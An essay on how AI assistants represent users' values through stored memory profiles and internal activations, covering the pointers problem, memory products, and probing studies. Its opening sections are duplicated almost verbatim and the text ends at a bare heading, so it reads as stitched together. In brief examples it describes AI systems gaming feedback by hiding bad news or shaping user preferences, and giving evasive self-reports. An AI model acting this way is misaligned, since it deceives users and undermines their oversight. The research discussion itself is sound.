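# Stored user profiles and internal representations as pointers to a person's values

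## What it means to point an AI at one person's values

AI assistants often work for one person over months, commenting on their drafts, answering their mail and booking their travel. Such an assistant needs a way to identify the person and what they value. A *pointer* is whatever an AI uses to pick out a particular person's values as the ones it should serve. In programming, a pointer is a small piece of data that holds the location of a larger one. Similarly, a pointer to someone's values need not contain those values, but it has to lead the AI to the right ones.

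Assistants built on large language models have two possible pointers to a user's values. One is a *stored profile*, a written record about the user that the product keeps between conversations and supplies to the model as text. Products differ in how much of this record they show, but in the simplest case the user can read and edit it. The other is the *internal user representation*, the part of the model's internal state that encodes guesses about the user's mood, expertise or aims and influences the model's answers. It forms as the model processes cues in the conversation. Users cannot read it directly, and researchers need special methods to turn it into words.

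### What a model computes and what it keeps

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at every position, and in doing so it can draw on the vectors at earlier positions. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, then roughly

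$$h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + f_l\big(h_1^{(l)}, \dots, h_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The vector for "knife" starts out the same wherever the word appears. A few layers later, it differs between "a blunt knife" and "a sharp knife" because the layers have mixed in information from the earlier words. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into probabilities for the next token. Software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

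The *activations* are the numbers a neural network computes while processing a given input. They consist of the vectors $h_i^{(l)}$ above and the intermediate results inside each $f_l$. The *weights* are the numbers that determine what each $f_l$ does. Training sets the weights, and in an ordinary product they are the same for every user. Apart from rounding, the weights and the input text fully determine the activations, so changing one sentence near the start of the text can change every activation after it.

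Activations are discarded when a conversation ends or soon after. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that its interface is stateless by default, so a developer's program has to send the full conversation with each request. In a beta version, the interface can store the conversation so that the program sends only new messages, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. Providers may also keep some activations briefly to save time on repeated computation, but this leaves no lasting record of the user.

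Each new conversation therefore starts from the model's weights and any text the software supplies. If an assistant uses the name of someone's dog from an earlier conversation, a program has stored a sentence about the dog and inserted it into the new one. A developer could also train a separate copy of the weights on one person's data, and those weights would then carry some information about that person. The internal user representation isn't stored, so the model rebuilds it every time from the text it has, which may include the profile.

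A stored user profile lasts and sits outside the model. The model's internal representation of the user disappears within the hour, but it affects the answer more directly, because text can only influence what a model writes through the model's activations.

### Saying, choosing, and wanting on reflection

Even a perfect pointer needs a defined target, and "what a person wants" could mean several things. It could mean what they say they want, what they choose (which economists call revealed preference), or their *idealized preferences*, which are what they would want if they were better informed and had reflected well. Philosophers disagree about what counts as reflecting well, but the rough idea is familiar to anyone who has been glad that a friend ignored their instructions.

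*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that alignment research rarely deals explicitly with the difference between values and preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains a model towards the answers human judges favour, cannot distinguish them either. It gives a judgement based on a deep moral commitment the same weight as one based on a passing taste for short paragraphs.

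People's statements and choices do differ in practice. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. The subjects then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. They could see their earlier choices as they wrote, and money depended on the result. Afterwards they made 13 more choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 71% of these later choices from a subject's instructions alone, and 74% from the earlier choices alone. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions.

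Three percentage points is a small gap, but Ellis and Huang's findings about what lies behind it are more telling. When an AI wrote the instructions in the same environment as the subjects, its text predicted about as well as the choice data. So text can carry the information, but people struggle to write it down. About half the subjects communicated better through choices, a quarter through their instructions, and for the remaining quarter it made no difference. The subjects could not tell which group they belonged to. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they picked the better one no more often than chance. Repeating the analysis with GPT-5.4 gave similar results.

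I would be careful about carrying this over to a profile of someone's whole life.

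## What it means to point an AI at one person's values

AI assistants often work for one person over months, commenting on drafts, answering mail, and booking travel. Such an assistant needs a way to determine who the person is and what they value. A *pointer* is whatever an AI uses to pick out a particular person's values as the thing it should serve. Programmers use the same word for a small piece of data that holds the location of a larger one. Like a postal address, a pointer to someone's values has to lead to the right place but doesn't have to contain what is there.

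An assistant built on a large language model has two possible pointers to a user's values. One is a *stored profile*, a written record about the user that the product keeps between conversations and supplies to the model as text. Products differ in how much of this record they show, but in the simplest case the user can read and edit it. The other forms without anyone writing it. As the model processes a conversation, part of its internal state comes to encode estimates of the user's mood, expertise or aims, based on cues in the conversation. To the extent that this part influences the model's answers, it is the *internal user representation*. The user cannot read it directly, and researchers need special methods to turn it into words. Which of the two deserves more trust, and for what purposes?

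### What a model computes and what it keeps

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at every position, and in doing so it can draw on the vectors at earlier positions. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, then roughly

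$$h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + f_l\big(h_1^{(l)}, \dots, h_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The vector for "knife" starts the same wherever the word appears. A few layers later it differs between "a blunt knife" and "a sharp knife", because the layers have added information from the preceding words. After the last layer, the model converts the last position's vector into probabilities, software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

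The *activations* are the numbers a neural network computes while processing a given input. They are the vectors $h_i^{(l)}$ above and the intermediate results inside each $f_l$. The *weights* are the numbers that define what each $f_l$ does. Training sets the weights, and in an ordinary product they are the same for every user. Together, the weights and the text determine the activations, apart from rounding. Changing one sentence near the start of the text can change every activation after it.

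The activations do not outlive the conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that its interface is stateless by default, so a program has to send the full conversation with each request. A beta feature lets the interface store the conversation so that the program sends only new messages, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. Providers may also keep some activations for a while to avoid repeating the same arithmetic, but this leaves no lasting representation of the user.

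A new conversation therefore starts from the weights, plus whatever text the software gives the model. If an assistant brings up the name of someone's dog from an earlier conversation, a program has stored a sentence about the dog and inserted it into the new one. A developer could also train a separate copy of the weights on one person's data, and those weights would then carry some information about that person. The model rebuilds its internal representation of the user each time from the text it is given, which may include the profile, and the representation itself is not stored.

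A stored user profile persists outside the model. An internal representation is temporary, but it affects the answer more directly, because text can influence what a model writes only through the model's activations.

### Saying, choosing, and wanting on reflection

Even a pointer that works perfectly needs a defined target, and "what a person wants" is ambiguous. It could mean what they say they want, what they choose (which economists call revealed preference), or their *idealized preferences*, which are what they would want if they were better informed and had reflected well. Philosophers disagree about what counts as reflecting well, but the rough idea is familiar to anyone who has been glad that a friend ignored their instructions.

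AI researchers often blur values and preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that alignment research rarely addresses the difference explicitly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, cannot distinguish them either. People judge a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they favour. A judgement that comes from a deep moral commitment counts the same as one that reflects a passing taste for short paragraphs.

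In practice, what people say they want sometimes differs from what they choose. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. The subjects then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. They could see their earlier choices as they wrote, and there was money at stake. Afterwards they made 13 more choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 71% of these later choices from a subject's instructions alone and 74% from the earlier choices alone. Two earlier choices were enough for it to predict as accurately as it did from the instructions.

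The gap of three percentage points is small, and it arises because people struggle to put into writing information that text can convey. When Ellis and Huang had an AI write the instructions, in the same environment as the subjects, its text predicted about as well as the choice data did. About half the subjects communicated better through choices, a quarter communicated better through instructions, and for the remaining quarter it made no difference. When subjects had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

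Lotteries are a narrow domain, and instructions about handling someone's work or health may work better or worse than instructions about risk. Ellis and Huang also scored both agents against subjects' later choices, so an agent would have scored lower for following a subject's considered wishes over their habits where the two conflicted.

The catch matters most for subjects who often violate expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk. Suppose someone takes 30 dollars for certain over an 80% chance of 45, but prefers a 20% chance of 45 to a 25% chance of 30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so the theory rules this combination out: if $u(30) > 0.8\,u(45)$, then $0.25\,u(30) > 0.2\,u(45)$. People often make such reversals, and choices beat instructions by the widest margin for the subjects who made them most often. An agent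 that learns from their choices will tend to reproduce the reversal. It is unclear whether it should, because some people would want to change one of the choices on seeing them side by side, while others would stand by both, and prediction scores can't be used to distinguish the two groups.

Developers already claim to aim for more than following literal instructions. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, defines helpfulness as care for people's "deep interests and intentions" and contrasts this with naive instruction-following. Anthropic also wants its models to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. These two aims are compatible until a person's instruction conflicts with their apparent interest, which is when a model needs a pointer to that person's values.

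The values an AI is pointed at can also change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly constructs preferences as well as revealing them. An assistant can score well on satisfying its user's requests either by serving the user or by shaping what the user comes to ask for, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

### The pointers problem

Another difficulty would remain even if people reported their wishes perfectly. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) traces it to the things that values are about.

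Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replaces the person with a simplified agent. The agent has a causal model of the world, which is a network of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. It observes a few of these variables directly, roughly the raw data of its senses; call them $O$. Most of the others, $X$, are *latent*: the agent infers them and never observes them. Trees, cars and other people's moods are all latent in this sense. The agent's utility function $u(X)$, which scores how good a state of the world is, takes latent variables as its inputs. People want their friends to be happy, and a friend's happiness is not a pattern of light on the retina. Having seen $o$, the agent picks the action $a$ that maximizes

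$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(X) \mid o, \text{do}(a)\big],$$

where $\text{do}(a)$ means that the agent brings the action about, and the agent's own model supplies the expectation. It never has to calculate $u$ in full. It only has to work out how $u$ changes with the variables its actions affect, so a person can value the happiness of strangers they will never think about.

An AI meant to help this person has its own model of the world, probably a better one, with its own variables. To raise $u(X)$, it needs a way to identify what $X$ corresponds to in its own model or in the world. The *pointers problem* is to find that correspondence where it exists, and to say what "correspondence" means. Using the person's model reproduces the person's mistakes, but the variables the person cares about may not be defined in the AI's own model.

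Watching the person's behaviour does not solve this problem. Define a new function $\tilde{u}(o,a) = \mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid o, \text{do}(a)]$, which depends only on what the agent sees and does. An agent that maximizes $\tilde{u}$ makes the same choices as the original agent. So we cannot tell from the choices alone that the person cares about anything behind the observations, and an AI that learns from them may end up serving the person's estimate of how things are going. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds lower when mass graves appear in the news, and the AI learns to prefer worlds where the killings go unreported.

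Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, gives a smaller example. Many psychologists think depression is a set of phenomena that reinforce each other, although people talk about it as one hidden thing that produces symptoms. Suppose a person's model has a single variable $D$ that causes poor sleep, low mood and lost concentration, and the person wants $D$ gone. The AI's model has no $D$, only the three symptoms, each reinforcing the others, so it is unclear what the AI should do.

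The AI could adopt the person's model and look for a single cause, which would make it worse at helping. It could convince the person that the depression has lifted, which would change only the person's estimate. Or it could translate $D$ into some combination of the three symptoms. Demski reads Wentworth as favouring translation, but doubts that a good translation always exists. If sleep recovers and mood does not, the person's model doesn't specify how much of $D$ is left, because in that model the symptoms share one cause.

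Demski proposes that the person's preferences should determine how to resolve the mismatch. He made the point in a comment under Wentworth's post, objecting to a solution imposed from outside, and developed it in the follow-up. The AI need not share the person's concept, but the person must have grounds, by their own standards, for believing that the AI's estimate of $D$ tracks the truth about $D$. Matching the person's own estimate would be the wrong test, since an AI could pass it by fooling them. People already extend this sort of trust. Someone might rely on an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are over their own, without holding the psychiatrist's theory of depression. It is also up to them whether to drop the idea of depression, after some thought, and restate the wish in terms of sleep and mood.

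Language models probably have at least some latent variables that match most everyday human concerns. Wentworth grants that some latent variables match real structure, since any good predictor would notice the recurring pattern that people call a tree. Language models also learn from human writing, so they have the word "depression" and much of what people mean by it. But having a concept does not make a model act on it, and an average of what people mean by a word can differ from what one person means. Humans are also more complicated than the simplified agent. In a review under the post, one reader objects that a person's world-model keeps changing as they learn, so an account of their values has to cover models they do not hold yet.

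### Ines

Ines writes essays and uses an assistant to comment on her drafts. She wrote in her profile that she wants blunt criticism. But in her messages she apologizes for a draft before the assistant has commented on it, asks twice whether it is worth finishing, and mentions that she shelved the last one after a harsh review. The model infers from these messages that she is anxious and easily discouraged, though she hasn't said so. She now pastes in a draft whose central argument fails. The assistant can open with the failure, or it can start with what works and present the failure as something she can fix.

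Her statement supports the first. Her choices are mixed evidence, since she gave up an essay after harsh criticism but keeps sending drafts and has left the line in her profile. The case leaves open what she would want on reflection. She may know that she fishes for reassurance and have written the line to guard against it, in which case a gentle answer would indulge the habit she was trying to break. Or she may have written it on a confident day, because she thought serious writers want bluntness, and would delete it if she counted the drafts she has abandoned.

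The example shows the pointers problem at the scale of one person, both in her own words and in the model's representation of her. By "blunt", Ines may mean "tell me the worst problem first" rather than "be harsh". The model's variable "easily discouraged" may not match anything in Ines, since some people apologize for their drafts out of good manners.

The two pointers also refer to Ines at different times. Demski compares an AI that always serves the person as they are now with one that serves the person as they were when they switched it on. The first AI's goal changes whenever the person does, while the second's stays fixed and may work against the person's later self. A profile that nobody has edited for a year resembles the second. A representation that the model builds from today's messages is closer to the first, and it can encode one afternoon's bad mood as a lasting trait.

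### Standards for comparing the pointers

*Accuracy* is how well the information in a pointer fits the person. It only makes sense relative to a target. The line about blunt criticism accurately records what Ines said, but it may be a poor guide to what she would want on reflection.

*Inspectability* is whether the person can find out what the pointer contains. A plain-language profile can be *legible*, meaning that the person it describes can read and understand it without special tools. Ines can read her profile, but she has no comparable way to discover that the model internally represents her as anxious, and an assistant that softens its comments may never mention why.

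*Correctability* is whether she can change it and have the change last. She can delete a line from a profile in seconds. If she tells the assistant that she is not anxious, the model may revise its guess for the rest of that conversation, but unless software stores the correction, the model will guess from her apologies again in the next one.

*Actual influence on behaviour* is how much the assistant's answers depend on the pointer, and the other standards do not guarantee it. Ines could have a profile that is true, readable and easy to edit, and still get softened criticism every time because the model's internal representation of her as nervous outweighs it. She could not discover this by reading the profile. Someone would have to change its line about criticism, keep everything else the same, and see whether the criticism she gets changes.

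## Stored profiles: what the user sees, what is kept and what the model receives

Ines could have typed her profile's line about blunt criticism into the assistant's settings, or told the assistant in a chat to remember it. The assistant could also have written it unprompted, after she grumbled in a conversation that her last reviewer was too polite. A line she typed or dictated records something she chose to say about herself for future use. One the assistant wrote can look identical on the screen, but it records a model's reading of something she said for another purpose.

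ChatGPT combines all of these. Users can write *custom instructions*, which OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes as direct guidance about what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. They can also ask ChatGPT to save a particular fact, and the model writes its own account of each user from past conversations.

### Who writes the entries

Users rarely ask an assistant to remember something. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat histories of 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained them through a right of access in EU data protection law and donated them. The histories logged every call to *bio*, the internal tool ChatGPT used to write its saved memories, so the researchers could pair each of the 2,050 memories with the user's message just before it. They searched these messages for words such as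 "remember", "save", "note that" and "forget", and found a request in only 84 of them (4%). ChatGPT created the other 96% of the memories without a request that the search could detect.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same result from a larger and very different group. The 7,051 memories they studied belonged to 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for trigger phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for some typos, and found that 4.64% of the memories came from requests.

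Keyword searches miss requests phrased in unusual words and count some messages that aren't requests. Dash and colleagues' list, for example, includes "store", which also appears in questions about groceries. But even if both searches had missed half of all requests, users would still have asked for fewer than one memory in ten.

Many of these entries concern what people want. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the memories by the mental states they describe. On a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs 93% of the time. About half the memories (52%) described some mental state, and 73% of those, or nearly two in five of all memories, recorded a desire, a category that covers preferences, wishes and goals. So ChatGPT was already storing a written record of its users' wants, though users had asked it to store very little of this.

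Most memories followed from what users had said. Given a user's full history, GPT-4o rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. The history included older memories, so a mistaken memory could have made a later one look supported. This probably had little effect, because the average rating only fell from 4.25 to 4.11 out of 5 when GPT-4o was given just the user's messages from the same conversation. Some of the ratings were low because GPT-4o did not have access to files that users had uploaded.

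When a stored profile is used as a pointer to someone's values, the inferred entries are the ones to worry about. One participant asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. That's a fair guess, but people also ask such things for a friend's birthday. Zaman and Hoque describe a related problem, in which ChatGPT stores a passing complaint as a lasting condition. For example, someone asks about a cough, and ChatGPT records that the user experiences a persistent dry cough. They give examples but no count, so it is hard to say how common this is.

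### Page, record and prompt

Products with memory handle text about the user in three layers. The *page* is what the product shows the user. The *record* is everything the product keeps and can draw on, which may include old chats, files and email as well as a profile. The *prompt* is the text the software sends the model for a given answer.

Write $R$ for the record. In a typical design the product makes the page $P$ by summarizing the record, and for each question $q$ it selects some text about the user, $T_q$, to put in the prompt:

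$$P = s(R), \qquad T_q = r(R, q).$$

The selection $r$ draws from the record, but the summary $s$ omits parts of it, so $T_q$ can contain a sentence that never appeared on the page.

Suppose the only line about writing on Ines's page says that she wants blunt criticism. The stored record also includes a chat from March in which she mentioned that a harsh review had stopped her writing for a week. When she pastes in a new draft, the software selects the March chat as relevant, and the model receives her remark about the review along with the draft. The model gives her gentle criticism. Ines opens her page to find out why, but it shows only her preference for blunt criticism.

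This can't happen in a product that stores only a short list, shows the user all of it, and copies it word for word into every conversation. A user who has read that list has read everything stored about them that the model will receive.

### ChatGPT, from a list to "dreaming"

ChatGPT's first memory feature was close to that simple design. OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024 as a list of short facts that users could search and delete. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of its current system, compares the list to someone who takes a few notes and forgets the rest. That was a limitation, but it also made the list worth reading, because if ChatGPT forgot whatever was not on the list, users could see everything it remembered about them.

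OpenAI also says that saved memories relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. The counts above suggest that most cues were weaker than an instruction. Dash and colleagues note that OpenAI's help pages did warn users at the time that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked.

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a first version of *dreaming*, a background process that writes memories from a user's past chats, and ChatGPT began to draw on material outside the list that users could see. That September the programmer Simon Willison described how OpenAI's software automatically put details of earlier conversations at the start of every new one. He objected that he could no longer tell what was going into the model's context.

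The current version arrived on 4 June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*). Dreaming now maintains the whole memory and updates it as time passes, so "is going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026". Users see the result as a *memory summary*, a page of prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports the results of OpenAI's tests of the new system against its predecessors. When ChatGPT had to recall a fact about the user, its success rate rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. For following preferences, such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian, the rate rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. For questions whose right answer changes over time, it rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

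OpenAI designed these tests and reported the figures itself. Taken at face value, the figures show a large improvement, though the model still failed to follow stated preferences in more than a quarter of the test cases. All three tests measure how well the model uses what the product has stored, so a system could get full marks without showing users any of it.

OpenAI is fairly frank that users may not see everything ChatGPT draws on. Its help page describes the memory summary as a high-level view that may omit details, which may be less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. ChatGPT can also list *Sources* under an answer, such as a past chat, a saved memory or an email. This list is the closest users get to seeing the prompt, but OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor that shaped the response.

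Users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers, which OpenAI recommends for anyone who wants more detail than the summary gives. But the model writes this reply too, using whatever the software selects for that question, so the reply can be incomplete in the same way.

A user can highlight a passage in the summary and choose "Don't mention this again", which, according to OpenAI, reduces future references to the information but leaves the original source in place. To remove a saved memory thoroughly, the user has to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then remove that information from the summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Deleting only the chat may leave the saved memory in place. Even when memory is off, OpenAI reserves the right to make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

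Some users wanted the old list of saved memories back. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, Deltarune argued that a summary cannot preserve exact details, exceptions and priorities. Others in the thread had used saved memories to store rules for how ChatGPT should revise their drafts or handle uncertainty. One user reported that important rules were now missing or only partly recalled. Another could no longer tell stored facts from the model's inferences. Someone in the thread compared saved memories to a database and the summary to a dashboard, and worried that a careful record of medication and follow-up dates would shrink to a remark about insomnia.

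The thread doesn't show how many users feel this way, because people who are content with a feature rarely start threads about it. It does show that when a detail is missing from the summary, users can't tell whether ChatGPT has lost it or still holds it without displaying it. An OpenAI staff member replied that the summary is not intended to replace saved memories. Where the option exists, users can switch back to the list, which OpenAI now calls the legacy experience, but Zaman and Hoque report that it was no longer the default by September 2026. To the best of their knowledge, the files users can export no longer contain the memory entries. If so, nobody can use the same method to repeat their count, or that of Dash and colleagues, on the current system.

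### Gemini and Claude

Google gave its assistant, Gemini, a memory summary in November 2026. Users had complained that they could not edit or delete individual memories, according to The Free Press Journal. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* reports that when the user opens the summary from the settings, Gemini generates a bulleted list of the major details it has gathered, sorted into categories. The user can rewrite or delete any line, or type a request for a change, and a memory history records the changes and when they were made. Google limited the launch to paying subscribers in the United States, but the reviewer in Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* could open the summary on a free account.

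Gemini's memory page lists only major details, so it is still a summary. Gemini can also use context from Gmail, YouTube and Google Search, and it is unclear how much of that the page covers. TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* reports that Gemini confused the reviewer's real interests with experiments they had run on the chatbot, another example of the Nirvana problem. The reviewer could correct this on the page. But removing an item does not delete the chat it came from, and turning memory off stops Gemini from learning new facts but does not erase the old ones.

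Anthropic moved Claude's memory back towards a list. Claude used to summarize a user's chats every 24 hours, and a small number of organizations still have that version. Since August 2026, Claude has saved separate topics during the conversation, on its own initiative or when the user asks. Anthropic promises in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that everything Claude remembers is in a list of short files, which the user can read, edit or delete one by one.

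By default, the list leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects. Users can opt in to including them, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves something about one of these subjects. The default protects privacy, but it can leave out values that a user would want the profile to represent. For example, a devout user's topics may cover her job and coding style but omit her faith, which matters most to her.

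The list also covers only what Anthropic calls memory. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a separate feature, available on paid plans, that lets Claude search a user's past chats. Text from an old chat can therefore reach the model without having been saved as a topic. Claude shows each search in the conversation and links to the chats it refers to, so the user can see when this happens but can't tell beforehand from the list. Users can switch the search off. Deleting a chat does not remove the topics Claude saved from it. Deleting a topic also leaves the chat in place, so a later search may bring the same information back.

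### Five conditions for a fully legible profile

Being legible is not enough for a profile that someone wants to rely on, because Ines could read and understand every word on her page and still be wrong about what the model would receive. A *fully legible* profile meets five conditions:

1. It is visible: the user can open it whenever they like.
2. It is understandable: the user can tell what each entry means.
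3. It is complete: no stored information about the user reaches the model unless it is in the profile.
4. It is editable: the user can change or delete any entry, and the change lasts.
5. It is effective: when the user changes an entry, the assistant's behaviour changes to match.

Only experiments, discussed later, can settle the fifth condition. The products' documentation and the reviews are enough to judge the other four.

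| Product | Visible | Understandable | Complete | Editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, memory summary | In part, as a high-level view | Yes, though facts and inferences blend | No, by OpenAI's own account | In part: users can correct the summary, but sources stay |
| ChatGPT, legacy saved memories | Yes, item by item | Yes | Not while ChatGPT also draws on chats, files or apps | Yes, but source chats stay |
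| Gemini, memory summary | In part, as a list of major details | Yes | Probably not | Yes, line by line, but source chats stay |
| Claude, topics | Yes, by Anthropic's account | Yes | Not while Claude can search past chats | Yes, topic by topic, but source chats stay |

Every product does well on understandability because each stores or shows plain language. The wording can still mislead, though. "Prefers direct feedback" is easy to read, but it doesn't tell Ines whether the assistant will start with the worst flaw or just leave out compliments.

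All of them have trouble with completeness, partly because a complete page has to list everything the product might use. Which details of an old chat are useful depends on what the user asks next. In OpenAI's example, a diver asks which flash trigger to buy for "my underwater photography setup". The answer depends on the exact camera, housing and strobes, which the diver mentioned months ago. A page that lists every such detail is too long for anyone to read, so a readable page has to leave some out. A product can avoid this problem by keeping less, as ChatGPT did in 2024, but then it no longer has details such as the diver's camera.

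For an assistant that is supposed to serve someone's values, the trade may be worth making selectively. An unlisted fact in the prompt, such as which strobe light someone owns, does little harm. An unlisted inference that the person can't take criticism does more, because it changes how the assistant treats them and they have no entry to dispute. A product could search old chats freely for facts about equipment and dates, but use claims about what the person wants only if those claims are listed on the page. None of the three companies describes such a rule, and it would be hard to enforce, because a model that reads an old chat about a camera can also pick up the user's mood from it.

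Making an edit last is similarly difficult. If a user deletes an entry but keeps the chat it came from, a background process that reviews past chats could draw the same conclusion again. To keep "easily discouraged" out of her profile after deleting it, Ines would also have to delete every conversation in which she apologized for a draft, or the product would have to record that she deleted the entry.

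### Who else can change the record

Both Ines and the model can change what the product keeps about her. The model writes most of the entries and can also carry out her edits. According to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*, a user modifies a topic by describing the change in a text box, and Claude then rewrites the file. The user has to read the result to be sure that Claude made the intended change.

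Connected apps let even more people influence a profile. ChatGPT can use Gmail as a source for memory, and other people write much of what is in anyone's inbox. If her sister or a shop sends Ines an email describing her as someone who loves a bargain, that description could in principle enter the assistant's memory of her. Gemini and Claude can import memories from other assistants, so a mistake in one company's profile can carry over to another's. Anyone who gets into the account can also edit the page.

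A history of changes helps here, because people rarely reread a profile they believe they know. Gemini keeps a dated history, and OpenAI offers version history for saved memories on some plans. Anthropic provides audit logs to its large business customers, but these do not record individual members' edits to memory. Without a history, Ines might see a line that someone else added and assume she had written it herself and forgotten.

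## What language models represent internally about their users

Even if Ines could read all the text the product gives the model, she would not see what the model infers from it. If the assistant treats her as a nervous writer, the reason lies in its activations. She could ask the assistant what it assumes about her, but its answer can be wrong or evasive. Researchers therefore build *read-outs*, methods that turn activations into a label or sentence that a person can read.

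### Two tests for a read-out

Suppose a read-out labels Ines "easily discouraged". The label is right if the model represents her that way, whatever her actual temperament. If she is tough and the model wrongly treats her as fragile, a read-out that labelled her "tough" would be wrong about the model, though true of Ines.

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research lab Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead compare a read-out with the model's *revealed belief*, which is what its answers show it assumes about the user, whether or not the assumption is stated or true. For example, suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. If the model gives the rate for the euro, it has assumed that the user lives in France or nearby.

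Let $h(x)$ be the activations after a conversation $x$, let $y(x)$ be the revealed belief, and let $\hat{y}(h)$ be the label that the read-out gives. The first test is whether

$$\hat{y}(h(x)) = y(x)$$

in most conversations. The second test is whether changing the representation changes the model's behaviour. Researchers alter the activations from $h$ to $h'$ so that the read-out gives a new label $y'$, leave the text alone, and check whether the model's answers now reveal $y'$.

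The second test is necessary because activations contain a lot of information that the model may not use. A barometer would pass the first test because it predicts the weather, but moving its needle does not change the weather. In Ines's case, researchers would shift the activations until the label changed from "easily discouraged" to "tough", then check whether the assistant criticized the same draft more bluntly. If it did, the read-out would have found something that affects how the assistant treats her.

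Passing both tests does not prove that a read-out has found the model's single true representation of the user. Choi and colleagues doubt that such a representation is well defined, and instead aim to predict the model's behavior, including after changes to its activations.

### A dashboard of the model's guesses

In 2024, a team from Harvard and Google Research showed a read-out of this kind to users while they chatted. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, worked with LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chat model whose weights Meta had released. They used *linear probes*, which are about the simplest read-outs there are. A probe multiplies each number in an activation vector $h$ by a weight, adds up the results, and squashes the sum into a probability:

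$$p = \sigma(\langle h, \theta \rangle).$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights (5,120 for this model) that researchers fit to labelled examples. Chen and colleagues trained a probe for each category of age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no suitable collection of real conversations with labelled users, so they generated 13,900 conversations by having GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat play users of each kind. They then added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to each conversation and read the activations at its last token. The probes reached accuracies of 94% to 98% on conversations kept out of training.

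To change the model's guesses, the team trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. They used a probe's weights as a direction, $\hat{v}$, and replaced $h$ with $h + 8\hat{v}$ in ten of the model's layers while it answered questions such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They produced two answers to each question, pushing the model towards opposite categories such as female and male, and asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the categories. GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute. It did so for only 80% to 93% when the directions came from the first set of probes, although those probes were slightly better at reading the attributes.

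More seriously, some of the changes affected the information the chatbot gave as well as its style. It had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

The dashboard, called TalkTuner, showed the model's current guess for each attribute next to the chat, with a confidence percentage. A user could pin an attribute to a different value and have the chatbot answer again. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the accuracy on role-played users. Over all turns, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

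In a study by Chen and colleagues, one man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and a dashboard of the model's guesses about him showed that it had classified him as a woman. The label was wrong but explained the answers. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases. A female participant found the answers better after she set the model's label for her gender to male. Most participants wanted to see the model's guesses, although five found seeing them uncomfortable. The group was small and highly educated, so other users may react differently.

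The dashboard could only show attributes that the researchers had chosen and trained probes for. These did not include traits like "easily discouraged", and adding one would have required a new set of labelled conversations.

### Transluce's decoder

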